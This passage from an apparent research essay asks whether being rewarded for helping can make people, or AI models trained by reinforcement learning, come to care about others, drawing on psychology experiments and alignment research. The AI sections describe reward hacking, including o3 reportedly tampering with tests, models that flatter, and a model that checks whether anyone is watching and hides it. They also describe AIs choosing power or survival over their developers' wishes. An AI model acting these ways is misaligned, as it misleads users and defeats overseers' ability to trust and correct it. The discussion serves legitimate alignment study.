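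Whether cooperating earned more than defecting depended mainly on how long the players stayed together. In the friendly version, the chance of another round with the same partner was 7/8, so on average seven more rounds followed. A player who defected gained 1 immediately. If the partner then refused to cooperate again, the defector lost 3 in each later round, or about 21 in all. In the harsh version, the chance of another round was only 1/8. Defecting gained 2 immediately and risked losing only about 0.4 in later rounds, so players soon learned to defect.

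After about fifty rounds, the 96 participants played several anonymous one-off games. In one, the dictator game, a player receives 100 units and decides how much to give to someone who can do nothing in return. Players from the friendly version gave 22.7 per cent on average, and those from the harsh version gave 9.5 per cent. The researchers had adjusted everyone's starting money so that the friendly players weren't richer, and the two groups reported similar moods.

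Players may have thought the recipient deserved more because their earlier partners had been decent. To make this less likely, the researchers repeated the experiment online with 237 people and told them that the recipient had not played in the earlier games. The friendly group still gave more, 27.4 per cent compared with 16.5 per cent.

We can't conclude that cooperating made people more generous, because neither experiment included a group that skipped the repeated games. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Christoph Engel found that people in dictator games give away about 28 per cent on average, almost exactly what the online players from the friendly version gave. The harsh version may therefore have lowered generosity without the friendly version raising it.

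The game also seems to have changed people's sense of what they ought to do rather than how much they cared about the recipient. Peysakhovich and Rand describe it as a norm. In a further experiment with 122 people, players from the friendly version were more willing to pay to punish strangers who had been selfish to someone else. Punishment left the selfish person worse off and didn't compensate the victim, so it is explained by a sense that selfishness is wrong rather than a desire that others fare well.

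The carry-over also appeared mainly among people who answer quickly. The researchers gave participants three arithmetic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The version of the game people had played strongly affected the 65 who got at least one puzzle wrong, but made no significant difference among the 31 who got all three right. This suggests that friendly players were following a rule of thumb, and that people who stopped to think could see it no longer paid.

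*From good institutions to good norms* describes an experiment that used punishment as the incentive. Participants repeatedly contributed to a common fund while a central authority punished those who gave too little. Afterwards they gave more in a dictator game than people who had played without the authority, though they were no more willing to punish others directly. So people can end up more generous with a threat of punishment than without one, but, as before, this may be because the comparison group became less generous after playing with people who gave little and went unpunished.

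### Paying children to help

The best-known evidence that rewards weaken motivation comes from a 1973 experiment on drawing. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett asked nursery-school children who liked felt-tip pens to draw with them. Some had been promised a certificate with a gold seal and ribbon, some received one as a surprise, and some received nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out during free play. The children who had expected the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who got nothing and 18 per cent for those who got the surprise certificate.

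The learning rule doesn't predict this. An estimate that rises with reward and falls without it should return to its old level, but the children who had expected a certificate drew only about half as much as those who had received nothing. Psychologists call this drop the overjustification effect. One explanation is that people infer their motives partly from their circumstances. A child who draws for a certificate concludes that the certificate was the reason, and then sees no reason to draw without one. The experiment shows that rewards can make an activity less enjoyable, but it doesn't show that they weaken care, because drawing doesn't help anyone.

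Warneken and Tomasello, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested whether the same thing happens with helping. An adult at a desk dropped a pen or a ball of paper and strained to reach it. Each of 36 toddlers helped five times. The adult gave twelve of them a cube each time, saying "For this, you get a cube", and they could use the cube to make a jingling machine work. The adult thanked and praised another twelve, and with the remaining twelve took the object and carried on.

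The researchers then stopped all rewards and praise, and put a musical toy in the far corner so that toddlers had to leave it to help. Toddlers whose help had met with no response helped on 89 per cent of trials, compared with 81 per cent for those who had been praised and 53 per cent for those who had been given cubes.

This shows that toddlers didn't need a payoff to help, and that introducing one made them help less after it stopped. It doesn't show that they had stopped caring. Only two of the 36 stopped helping altogether, and the twelve who had earned cubes may have been disappointed or waiting for the cubes to start again. Either reaction could wear off within a day.

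Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, found that the effect could extend to a different kind of generosity. A child and a puppet pulled a rope together to release marbles, and the child got three while the puppet got one. In the rewarded group, the puppet offered the child a small gift, such as a balloon, for evening up the split. After the puppet stopped offering gifts, these children shared fewer marbles than children who had received praise or no response. They also gave away fewer stickers in a dictator game, where five of the 16 refused to share any, compared with one child in the praise group and none in the no-response group.

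Ulber and colleagues ran a second study in case the rewarded children had shared less because they were annoyed with the puppet, which still had plenty of gifts and wouldn't hand them over. This time the experimenter gave out the rewards, and rewarded children again shared less, so annoyance with the puppet doesn't fully explain the result.

Richard Fabes and colleagues reported a similar effect in 1989 in children aged 6 to 12. As Dewar (2020) describes it, the children sorted paper to help children in hospital, and some received a small toy for it. Given a second chance to sort paper, those who had received toys spent less time on it and got less done. The drop was largest for children whose parents regularly used such rewards at home. But nobody mentioned the children in hospital the second time, so a child who cared about them might not have realised that sorting more paper would help.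 The experiment is therefore better evidence of willingness to keep sorting paper than of care.

In *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, Zapata (2024) repeated Warneken and Tomasello's procedure with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped cooperating. This is compatible with the original result, since children can keep helping but do so less often. Kohn (2015), a long-standing critic of rewards, cites a study of seven- to nine-year-olds who were rewarded for donating to another child or fined for not helping. They were less likely than other children to explain their behaviour as something they wanted to do. We would expect this if children infer their motives from their circumstances, but a child who mentions the reward may simply be reporting the real motive.

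All these experiments began with children who were already willing. Warneken and Tomasello dropped toddlers who helped fewer than five times, and Ulber and colleagues dropped children who refused to share even once. This makes sense in a study of whether rewards can damage a motive, because the motive has to exist first. But the newcomer began with little or no wish to carry the bags, and so did most of the people in Allport's stories. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that rewards might do some good where a child has little inclination to help. The experiments are therefore a warning against paying people who already care, but much weaker evidence about whether payment could start someone caring.

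### Fines and compulsory volunteering

Penalties can also have lasting effects. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed at the higher rate after the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

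Many people read this as evidence that the fine destroyed the parents' consideration for the teachers. Perhaps it did, by turning a favour into a service with a price, which the parents then continued to treat as a service. Behavioral Scientist's *Infans economicus* argues more broadly that incentives can't substitute for genuine concern for others. But Gneezy and Rustichini also considered that the parents may have been punctual partly out of caution. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared losing their place. If so, the small fine removed that caution by showing them that nothing very bad would happen. The researchers also observed the parents for only four weeks after dropping the fine.

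Compulsion has had different effects. Arthur Stukas, Mark Snyder and Gil Clary (1999) followed American students who had to do community service to graduate. Students who had volunteered more were generally more likely to say they would volunteer in future, but this did not hold among those who felt strongly that the college was controlling them.

They also ran an experiment in which students were either required to help or allowed to choose. Among students who had said beforehand that they probably wouldn't volunteer freely, those required to help had weaker intentions to volunteer later. Students who were already inclined to volunteer were largely unaffected. This doesn't fit well with the idea that rewards and pressure do most harm to people who are already motivated. It is also evidence against the hope that compulsion will make reluctant people willing, as fear of the law helped to do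 for Allport's reluctant mother. But she had years to change, while these students reported their intentions soon afterwards, and people don't always do what they intend.

### Two readings of the same experiments

By the 1990s psychologists had run about a hundred experiments on how rewards affect later interest in an activity, but they disagreed about what the results showed. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 of these experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in an activity for itself. They found that praise increased it, and that it decreased only when people expected a tangible reward and got it just for doing the task.

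Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments and reached a much more negative conclusion about rewards. Rewards for taking part reduced the time people later chose to spend on the activity by 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another), rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28. A drop of 0.40 puts the average rewarded person below about 66 per cent of those who received nothing. Praise increased free time on the activity by 0.33. Tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children's interest than to college students'.

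Much of the dispute was about boring tasks. Deci and colleagues argued that Cameron and Pierce had hidden the harm by including dull tasks in their averages, since people had no interest in those tasks to lose. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in 2001 with a new analysis of 145 studies that separated dull tasks from interesting ones. Rewards increased the time people later chose to spend on dull tasks. Tangible rewards reduced the time they spent on interesting tasks if the rewards were expected and only loosely tied to performance. Despite the tone of their dispute, both sides had by then found that praise usually helps, and that promising people a prize for something they already enjoy often makes them do less of it afterwards.

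Helping is harder to classify as fun or dull. Picking up a dropped pen seems to be fun for a toddler. Carrying someone's shopping up two flights of stairs is dull, so by Cameron's analysis the favours might have left the newcomer keener to help. But nearly all the experiments in these analyses used puzzles, games and drawing, where the participant's effort helped nobody else, so none of the averages measures what happens to someone's concern for a person when the payment stops.

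### Making an outside demand one's own

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory is the best-developed attempt to explain when outside pressure becomes a person's own motive. They hold that people need to feel that they choose their actions, are good at things and are close to others. A reward that seems controlling frustrates the need for choice and weakens motivation. One that people take mainly as a sign that they have done well can strengthen it, which is why praise usually works better than prizes. But praise can also be controlling if someone uses it to pressure people.

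In internalisation, an aim imposed from outside becomes a person's own. The theory divides this process into stages. At first the newcomer would carry the bags only for her free Thursdays. Later she might do it because she would feel guilty otherwise, which Deci and Ryan call introjection. If she came to believe that people should look after their neighbours, that would be identification. At the final stage, integration, this belief would fit with everything else she values.

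A 1994 experiment by Deci and colleagues shows why the stages matter. They gave people a boring computer task and varied whether they explained why it was useful, whether they admitted it was dull, and whether they spoke in terms of choice or obligation. People who received more of this support did more of the task later, when they were free to stop. Among them, those who did the most also said they valued and enjoyed it more. Some people with little support also kept going, but those who did the most in that group tended to feel worse about it. So people can persist equally well out of conviction or inner pressure, and someone counting Saturdays couldn't tell which.

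In this theory, "intrinsic motivation" means doing something out of interest or enjoyment, which can mislead here. If the newcomer hates the stairs and climbs them only so that the old man will eat, Deci and Ryan would call her motivation extrinsic, however well she has integrated it. In this report's terms, she has an intrinsic desire for his welfare and an instrumental desire to carry the bags. A reward could spoil her enjoyment of helping without reducing her care for him, or make her love helping without making her care more about him.

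With that distinction, the theory explains much of the evidence. In the children's experiments, adults offered a deal before the child acted, so the reward was both controlling and expected. Praise did no harm, and Ulber and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Grusec and Redler in which praise led children aged five to eight to donate more to poor children. Students who felt controlled gained less from volunteering. In Lepper's experiment, a surprise certificate did no harm, since the child could hardly have been drawing to get it.

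Surprise also helped in Hein's study, but there it helped by producing a larger learning signal about the person who had been kind. A neighbour who offers to mind the boy before anyone has mentioned shopping would benefit from both effects. He would benefit less if he offered on the condition that she carried the bags. The newcomer and the woman both understood their arrangement as a trade, so it probably had some of the drawbacks of a deal, though his first few favours may have surprised her.

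The experiment in which a central authority punished people for giving too little is harder to explain with this theory. The punishment was about as controlling as a laboratory allows, yet people gave more afterwards. Perhaps they had accepted the authority's rule as fair, but then we need to know in advance which threats people will accept. An equally good explanation is that people learn from what everyone around them does, and under the authority they saw nearly everyone contribute.

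Brain scans suggest that payment, while on offer, changes how people decide to help. *The bright and dark sides of egoism* re-examines scans of 31 people who could help someone out of empathy, sometimes with a money bonus for themselves. They showed more activity in regions associated with sharing another person's pain when there was no bonus, and more in a region associated with working out what others think and overcoming selfish impulses when there was one. This fits the idea that a bonus displaces feeling for the other person, but Chakroff and Young explain that such evidence is weak because the same reward regions may be active in someone who hopes for a good reputation and in someone who finds helping rewarding in itself. They see similar ambiguities in the regions associated with understanding others.

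What the reward depends on may matter even more. The toddlers earned a cube for handing over the pen, whether or not the adult benefited. Zhang and Hackel's participants earned money when the character was happy, without having to do anything. If reward strengthens whatever reliably comes before it, the cubes should make toddlers value handing things over, and the money should make participants value the character's happiness. This could explain why Zhang and Hackel found more concern while the other studies found less helping. But the studies also differed in participants' ages, whether anyone announced a deal, and what the researchers measured, so testing this explanation requires an experiment that changes only what the reward depends on.

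The newcomer carried her neighbour's shopping, and in return he minded her son on Thursdays, but he could only do it when he was well. If he had flu, she went without his help that Thursday. Two years of this might have taught her to hope he was in good health, apart from any duty she felt about the shopping.

### What the three tests show about these studies

Most of the studies remove the payoff, as the first of the three tests for care requires. Few go further.

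| Study | Payoff removed | Easier way out offered | Old act made useless, new act useful | What the result supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and Hackel | Yes, and some gifts cost points | No | Only the new act | Concern for the character, or borrowed value |
| Hein and colleagues | Nobody had a chance to help | No | No | A stronger reaction to others' pain |
| Peysakhovich and Rand | Yes | No | Only the new act | A norm of generosity carried over |
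| Warneken and Tomasello | Yes | Partly, since toddlers could stay with a toy | No | Early willingness to help, which reward reduced |
| Ulber and colleagues | Yes | No | Only the new act | Less sharing, including of a new kind |
| Fabes and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Less work on the same task |
| Gneezy and Rustichini | Yes, the fine ended | No | No | Continued lateness |
| Stukas and colleagues | Yes, but they measured intentions | No | No | Weaker intentions among reluctant students |

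None of these studies shows that people who began helping for a payoff came to care. Zhang and Hackel's comes closest, but its participants hadn't been helping anyone when they received the payoff. The strongest evidence of an existing wish to help comes from Warneken and Tomasello's unrewarded toddlers, who helped an adult on 89 per cent of trials even though they often had to leave an attractive toy to do so. But they might have helped because they enjoyed handing things over.

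The missing experiment would test whether paying people to help someone makes them care about that person. Researchers would pay people for several weeks to help a particular person, and have others meet the same person equally often without pay. Then they would stop the payments and change the person's needs, so that the familiar help became useless or harmful and an unfamiliar kind became valuable. If the payments had created care, the paid group would switch to the new kind more often than the unpaid group. If both groups switched equally often, acquaintance would be enough to explain the switching, as McDougall might say of the mother and her child.

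### Blood donors and the people who drop out

These studies last months at most, and many last only minutes, whereas some people give blood for decades. Jane Piliavin and Peter Callero studied how people become regular donors, most fully in *Giving Blood* (1991). On their account, people often first donate because of an outside prompt, such as a friend who is going or a collection at work. With repeated donations, they come to see themselves as blood donors and give because it is part of who they are. This looks like Allport's functional autonomy in a large number of ordinary people.

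But the motive that grows seems to be attachment to a role. Lee, Piliavin and Call found that people's identity as donors of time, money or blood was linked to what others expected of them, the example others set, their own norms and their past giving. Feelings of moral obligation mattered more for blood than for time or money. A strong sense of obligation is admirable, but a donor can feel it without thinking much about the patient.

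Ferguson reports a more direct comparison, in which researchers asked 309 donors to give their reasons for donating in their own words. People on their second or third donation were five times as likely as first-time donors to mention warm glow, the good feeling that comes from giving, and people on their fourth or later donation were three times as likely. Wanting to help others for their sake was among the ten most common reasons, but repeat donors mentioned it no more often than first-time donors did. If reasons do change as people keep donating, they shift mostly towards enjoying giving.

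Repeat blood donors may be more likely than first-time donors to feel a warm glow from giving simply because people who dislike giving blood tend to stop. Suppose 20 out of 100 first-time donors feel the glow, and half of them return, compared with a tenth of the other 80. The returning donors will then be ten people with the glow and eight without. The share who feel it has risen from 20% to about 56%, even though nobody's motives have changed.

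Asking donors about their past doesn't solve the problem. *The blood donation experience* describes a survey of 531 people at a Swedish blood centre about why they first donated and why they continued. All of them were returning donors, so the survey missed people who had quit. Someone who now thinks of herself as generous may also remember her first visit as more generous than it was. Santa Clara University's *Giving Blood* points out that active donors are more likely than others to volunteer and give to charity, and suggests that learning to give in one setting may carry over to others. But generous people might do all three even if none of these activities leads to the others.

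A field experiment avoids some of these difficulties, because the researchers decide who gets the reward. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2014) worked with the American Red Cross to offer some people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 for giving blood. The offers led more people to donate, and larger cards had a larger effect, but there was no long-term effect on donation. A single small reward evidently neither made people regular donors nor put them off. The experiment does not show whether years of rewards would do either.

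A study of how donors' reasons change between the first visit and the fiftieth would have to start with many people who never make a second. The newcomer, like the donor who stays, is an example selected because she continued: we chose her because she still carries the old man's shopping. If nine other people in the street had made the same bargain with him and stopped helping when he sold his car, her devotion might reflect something about her that was there before the favours began.

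## The case that an AI rewarded for cooperating could come to care

AI developers can train the same model twice with different rewards, and they chose the rule by which reward changes it. Nobody can run a comparable test on the newcomer by sending her back to her first Saturday to see how she would have turned out with different favours, or with none. Some researchers think a model trained with rewards could end up wanting people to fare well.

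### How reward changes a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers have it predict each next word in a large amount of human writing and adjust the weights to make the right word more likely. At this stage it can continue a love letter or a ransom note equally well. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually begins with showing it examples of good replies. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own replies, a person or another program scores them, and the scores are used to adjust the weights.

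Many methods for this last step use a policy-gradient rule. In its simplest form, the rule is

θ becomes θ + a × r × ∇ log π(act | situation)

Here θ is the weights, r is the reward and a is the size of the step. π(act | situation) is the probability the model gave the act it chose, and ∇ log π is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. So after a rewarded act, the rule changes the weights to make that act more likely in that situation, and changes them more if the reward was larger.

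Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and helps with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). When θ is 0, it helps half the time. The gradient after helping is 1 minus the probability of helping. If a and r are both 1, one rewarded act raises θ from 0 to 0.5 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.62. A second raises θ to 0.88 and the probability to 0.71.

The newcomer's V fell when the reward failed to arrive because it was a prediction of reward, whereas this θ is only a tendency to act. Many versions of the rule also estimate the expected reward and subtract it from r to make learning steadier, but the finished model doesn't use that estimate to choose actions. McClelland's objection to Allport, that a means has value only because of the reward it leads to, therefore doesn't automatically apply to such a model. It could still apply if the network learned to predict reward and acted on its predictions.

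### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that a system trained by reward need not end up wanting reward. Many people had assumed that it would, which would mean it could help others only as a means to reward. Turner argued that this assumption confuses what reward does with what the system pursues. For example, someone goes out for pizza thinking about friends and the shop round the corner. The taste triggers a reward signal in the brain, which makes those thoughts more likely to guide the person next time. Few of those thoughts were about reward, so there is no particular reason for reward to become the aim.

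Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever led it to pick up rubbish. Later the robot learns about the button and could press it itself, but nothing has strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of button presses. A robot that wants the rubbish cleared can also see that pressing the button would make it stop bothering to clear it. Most people avoid cocaine for much the same reason, although it would be very rewarding.

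Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that seek it, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. By the same reasoning, if a model earns reward only when it leaves people better off, training favours wanting to leave them better off just as much.

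Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. Turner originally argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to the act, but wrote in November 2022 that this is not true in general. A policy-gradient update changes whichever weights would make the act more likely, including some that contributed little to it. Rewarding a model that helps mostly to win approval could therefore also strengthen a weak concern for the user that had hardly affected its choice.

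Turner still thinks reward is unlikely to become a model's main aim by itself, but in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* considers it more likely than in 2022. The earlier view relied partly on timing, since people come to value their friends long before they learn that brains have reward systems. A language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that the training can strengthen. In a reply to the essay, one commenter argued that OpenAI's o3 seemed to want to "solve the task", even by tampering with the tests that checked its work. That aim is closer to the reward than to what the user intended, but it isn't a desire for reward itself.

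### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope had meanwhile proposed an account of how rewarded decisions build values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time these form a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. Someone with a friendship shard is inclined to see friends when the chance arises, without first calculating how rewarding it will be.

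The theory gives part of the answer Bertocci wanted from Allport. It suggests that the old means that become ends are the ones a person had in mind when making decisions that were rewarded. Even if the newcomer only wanted her free Thursdays, she had to think about the neighbour to get them. She noticed that he was out of milk and bought some. Each favour strengthened the link between his need and her response, and after enough favours, his being out of milk might move her to help without any thought of Thursday. A model that earns reward by solving users' problems also has to work out what they need.

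This could fall well short of care. A shard that becomes active only when there are bags in the hall would not prompt the newcomer to read the hospital letters. And if her thoughts on Saturdays were mostly about her son, the favours would mostly have strengthened those thoughts.

According to AXRP's (2023) introduction to an interview with Pope, shard theory started from the idea that AI training has a lot in common with how people learn within a lifetime. Pope became more confident that AI would go well. *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) reports that Pope and Nora Belrose estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, which Byrnes considers far too low. The later essay shows that Turner became somewhat less confident that models would not seek reward.

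Other researchers have since asked whether the theory fits models that reason in writing before they answer. In a reply to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one commenter accepts that it describes current language models fairly well but considers it a better theory of animals than of adult humans. The commenter expects it to stop fitting AI systems as they become smarter and more reflective. If so, shards of care might form in training but not last.

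### Signs of reward that become goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a similar process "associative value accretion" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People start with a few simple preferences and a disposition to acquire others from experience, so someone who gets to know another person may come to value that person's welfare for itself. Bostrom thought an AI could in principle acquire values this way, but the human dispositions might be complicated and hard to copy. An AI with a poor copy would acquire different final goals from the same experiences. After the newcomer's two years, for example, it might value the stairs for their own sake.

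In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues say more simply that in people, conditioned reinforcers become goals. They call the resulting goal changes "motivation drift". Their best example is a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it, loses her faith, and still thinks the poor deserve help. She may find a new justification in moral philosophy or plain decency. Herd and colleagues argue that she had already come to value helping the poor for its own sake, through its link with her older goal.

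Allport would have recognised this as functional autonomy, and it acts as a safeguard because her kindness survives the loss of the belief that supported it. An AI whose every act depended on one fixed goal would lack that safeguard, and all its behaviour could change at once if it learned something that changed how it understood the goal. But the same process also leads people to care about wealth, redecorating and stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry, so an AI designed to form goals by association might not form the ones its makers wanted.

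Herd and colleagues argue from everyday examples rather than an experiment, and their argument is about a system modeled on the human brain. The policy-gradient rule has no step in which a predictor takes on the value of what it predicts. A large network might learn to do something equivalent, but we would need separate evidence that it does.

### Two models that help equally often

Suppose developers train two versions of a model. Version A chooses the reply it expects the person scoring it to approve of, while version B chooses the reply it expects to leave the user better off. In all 1,000 training conversations, the most useful reply is also the one that wins approval. Each version gives that reply 980 times, so both earn the same reward of 980 points.

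The policy-gradient rule doesn't favour a model that helps for the reward over one that cares about helping, or the reverse, because it uses the situation, the act and the reward and has no term for the model's reason for acting. When both models give the same replies, they get the same scores, and the rule makes those replies more likely in both.

The two versions can behave differently when a user proudly shares a business plan with a fatal flaw. A praises the plan if it expects praise to score well, while B points out the flaw. If the scorer prefers praise, training pushes B towards flattery. If the scorer rewards honesty, A also learns to point out flaws, because that wins approval, and both versions behave the same way again. So good scoring can stop training from favouring A without giving B any advantage.

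*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains that several different motives can earn the highest reward, so which one a model ends up with also depends on what training made likely from the start. The post compares this to updating a probability on evidence. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, care was three times as likely to develop as approval-seeking. A thousand conversations in which both motives earn the same reward leave the odds at 3 to 1. If scorers then prefer flattery in ten conversations, and each one cuts the odds by a tenth, the odds fall to 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a few badly scored conversations could cancel a large initial advantage.

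Real training doesn't push this hard in every direction. According to the same post, many current models probably never try, during reinforcement learning, some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, and so remain closer to what they learned from text. The difference between A and B can still be enormous after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, stresses that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once people are using the system.

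### What a model brings from human writing

A single network could also contain both motives. Suppose it registers the user's need with strength 2 and the prospect of approval with strength 1, and multiplies each by a weight to decide whether to help. The policy-gradient rule changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so after every rewarded act the weight on need grows twice as much as the weight on approval. The need signal is also twice as strong, so its influence on the decision grows four times as fast as approval's. If the network registered approval more strongly, approval's influence would grow faster.

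So it matters what a model has learned to detect from human writing before anyone rewards it. Advice columns, nursing manuals and letters between friends are full of people working out what someone else needs, which could make concern for the user easy to learn. But human writing also contains many flatterers and many stories about machines that turn on their makers.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, learned from real people and fiction, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If this is right, rewarding a helpful reply makes the model more likely to simulate any character who would have given it, and some of those characters care about people. A caring character would also bring habits that nobody had rewarded, such as reading the hospital letters and no longer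 delivering food that goes in the bin.

An AI could get its care from the people who wrote its training text, and reward for cooperating would only bring that care out. This is a more promising route than long practice at helping for a payoff, but it is not the one Allport described, in which a person who first does something for a payoff comes to want to do it for its own sake. Rewarding help also doesn't favor an AI that cares over one that helps only for the reward, as long as both give the same reply. And an AI that has long played a caring character could still switch to another.

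The best evidence that early training text has a lasting effect comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of which served an AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios that matched the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
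| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the text. All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to behave well, the model whose training text included documents about good AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

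These results make it plausible that training on writing by caring people could make an AI more likely to come to care, but Tice and colleagues didn't test that. Their documents described well-behaved AIs rather than caring people, and many of the good choices consisted of respecting the developers' wishes, which an obedient model could do without caring about anyone. The post-training also relied on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse replies, so the results don't show what would survive a long course of reinforcement learning. It is also puzzling that, after post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs chose badly less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

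*Value Drifts* (2025) reports that different methods of training models on people's preferences produced different values, even with the same preference data. Two companies could therefore reward the same helpful replies and still end up with models that have different values.

### When the reason for helping drops out

The behavioral selection post also describes a change much closer to functional autonomy. A model might seek reward in training only because it has a long-term plan and wants to keep its developers happy until it can carry the plan out. Since training only ever requires it to get reward, the parts of the network that serve the plan go unused and may waste away, leaving a model that wants reward for its own sake. The post calls this "the instrumental becomes the terminal".

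Version A might change in a similar way. Before helping, A checks whether the scorer will approve. If the answer has been yes in every training conversation, the check never changes what A does, and a network that skipped it would earn the same reward with less computation. If training tends to favour simpler or faster networks, as many researchers suspect, A might lose the check and help people whether or not anyone would approve.

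A earns the same reward whether or not it checks if anyone is watching, so whether it drops the check depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. Developers who caught A checking would also have trouble knowing whether more training would remove the check or only hide it.

The larger uncertainty is what would remain with the check gone. A might want users to fare well, or it might only have a strong tendency to produce helpful-looking replies. Varied training somewhat favours the first, because a model that helps with tax returns, grief and broken boilers can't rely on a fixed routine and has to work out what each person needs. The newcomer, who ran errands for one neighbour, had much less variety. But a model can work out what people need and still want only to have done the job well, like Allport's good workman.

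### Predicting what people want

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), Kaj Sotala argues that this ability to work out what people need is most of what caring requires. People constantly simulate one another. For example, two people carrying a table usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can predict what the other would agree to. Sotala thinks caring adds only a liking for outcomes in which the other person gets what the simulation predicts they want.

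Sotala has no interest in ball-jointed dolls but is happy to hear that a friend who collects them has found a new one. If the friend lost interest in them, Sotala would want to know, so as to stop encouraging the collecting. If kindness is this simple, it should be fairly easy to produce in any AI that understands people well enough to follow their instructions. Sotala disagrees with Soares, who thinks human kindness depends on many details of how our ancestors lived. Sotala accepts that these details determine when people feel kind and when they feel envious or afraid, but not that they determine what kindness is.

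One objection is that an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, and one of Sotala's own examples supports this. A servant who carries a table with a despot has to predict the despot's wishes very accurately to avoid punishment, and may still hate him. An AI could use an excellent simulation of people in the same way. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* predicts roughly this outcome, in which an AI easily works out what people want but cares about something else that happened to coincide with it in training.

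One reader of Sotala's post said that kindness may feel simple to people only because they can't observe the complicated processes behind it. Another suggested testing whether caring is simple by trying to write a short program that does it. Sotala also concedes that people may understand one another partly by using their own minds as a model, which a language model can't do in the same way, although it often predicts people well without this.

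Even if Sotala is right, wanting people's preferences fulfilled differs from wanting them to fare well. The neighbour who hides his falls from his doctor, for example, would much prefer the newcomer to keep quiet. Sotala allows for overriding what someone wants now if they would be grateful later, as parents do with small children, but admits that such judgements vary between cultures. An AI might also adopt one person's or one group's preferences and impose them on everyone else.

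So the hypothesis leaves less to explain, but it doesn't explain how predicting what a user needs would come to motivate a model to help. Rewarded helping is one possible explanation. Each time a model predicts what a user needs, acts on the prediction and earns reward, training can strengthen the link from the prediction to the act, which would be enough to make the prediction motivate the model. This would amount to care if the link held when only the person's welfare was at stake.

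### After the rewards stop

Most developers stop changing a model's weights before they release it, so a helpful disposition can't fade afterwards through lack of reward (extinction). The evidence Allport relied on most, that a motive persists after its reward ends, therefore can't show whether a model cares. A person who keeps helping for years without reward has at least had the chance to learn that the reward is gone. A released model's dispositions stay fixed, so version A's approval-seeking will persist as much as version B's caring.

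A fixed disposition can still respond to new information. If A reads that nobody will score the conversation, it may stop trying at once, as the newcomer could have stopped the day her neighbour sold the car. Developers can't tell the versions apart by waiting, so they have to change what the model believes about the payoff.

Some systems may keep learning after release, and whether they keep helping then depends partly on the learning rule. Under the simplest policy-gradient rule, unlike the rule for the newcomer's V, a reward of 0 changes nothing. Versions that subtract an expected reward can shift the model's tendencies either way after a single act, but if every act now earns the same reward, the shifts cancel out on average. Helping would therefore not fade just because nobody rewarded it, but it would become less likely if something else earned more reward. Suppose users give honest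 help 0.8 points on average and flattery 1. A model that kept learning from those scores would drift towards flattery, even though honest help still earned plenty of reward.

Continued learning can also change what a model takes its goal to be. Herd and colleagues call this "representation drift", and give the example of someone who decides that cows count as pets and so deserve the same protection. Such drift would widen a model's care. But they also imagine an agent that values fluffy rabbits and decides to simulate them, because real rabbits are more trouble to keep alive. A model that had learned to care about the neighbour through reports that he was eating well could drift in the same way, and come to care about the reports instead of him.

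## The case that an AI would acquire a different aim instead

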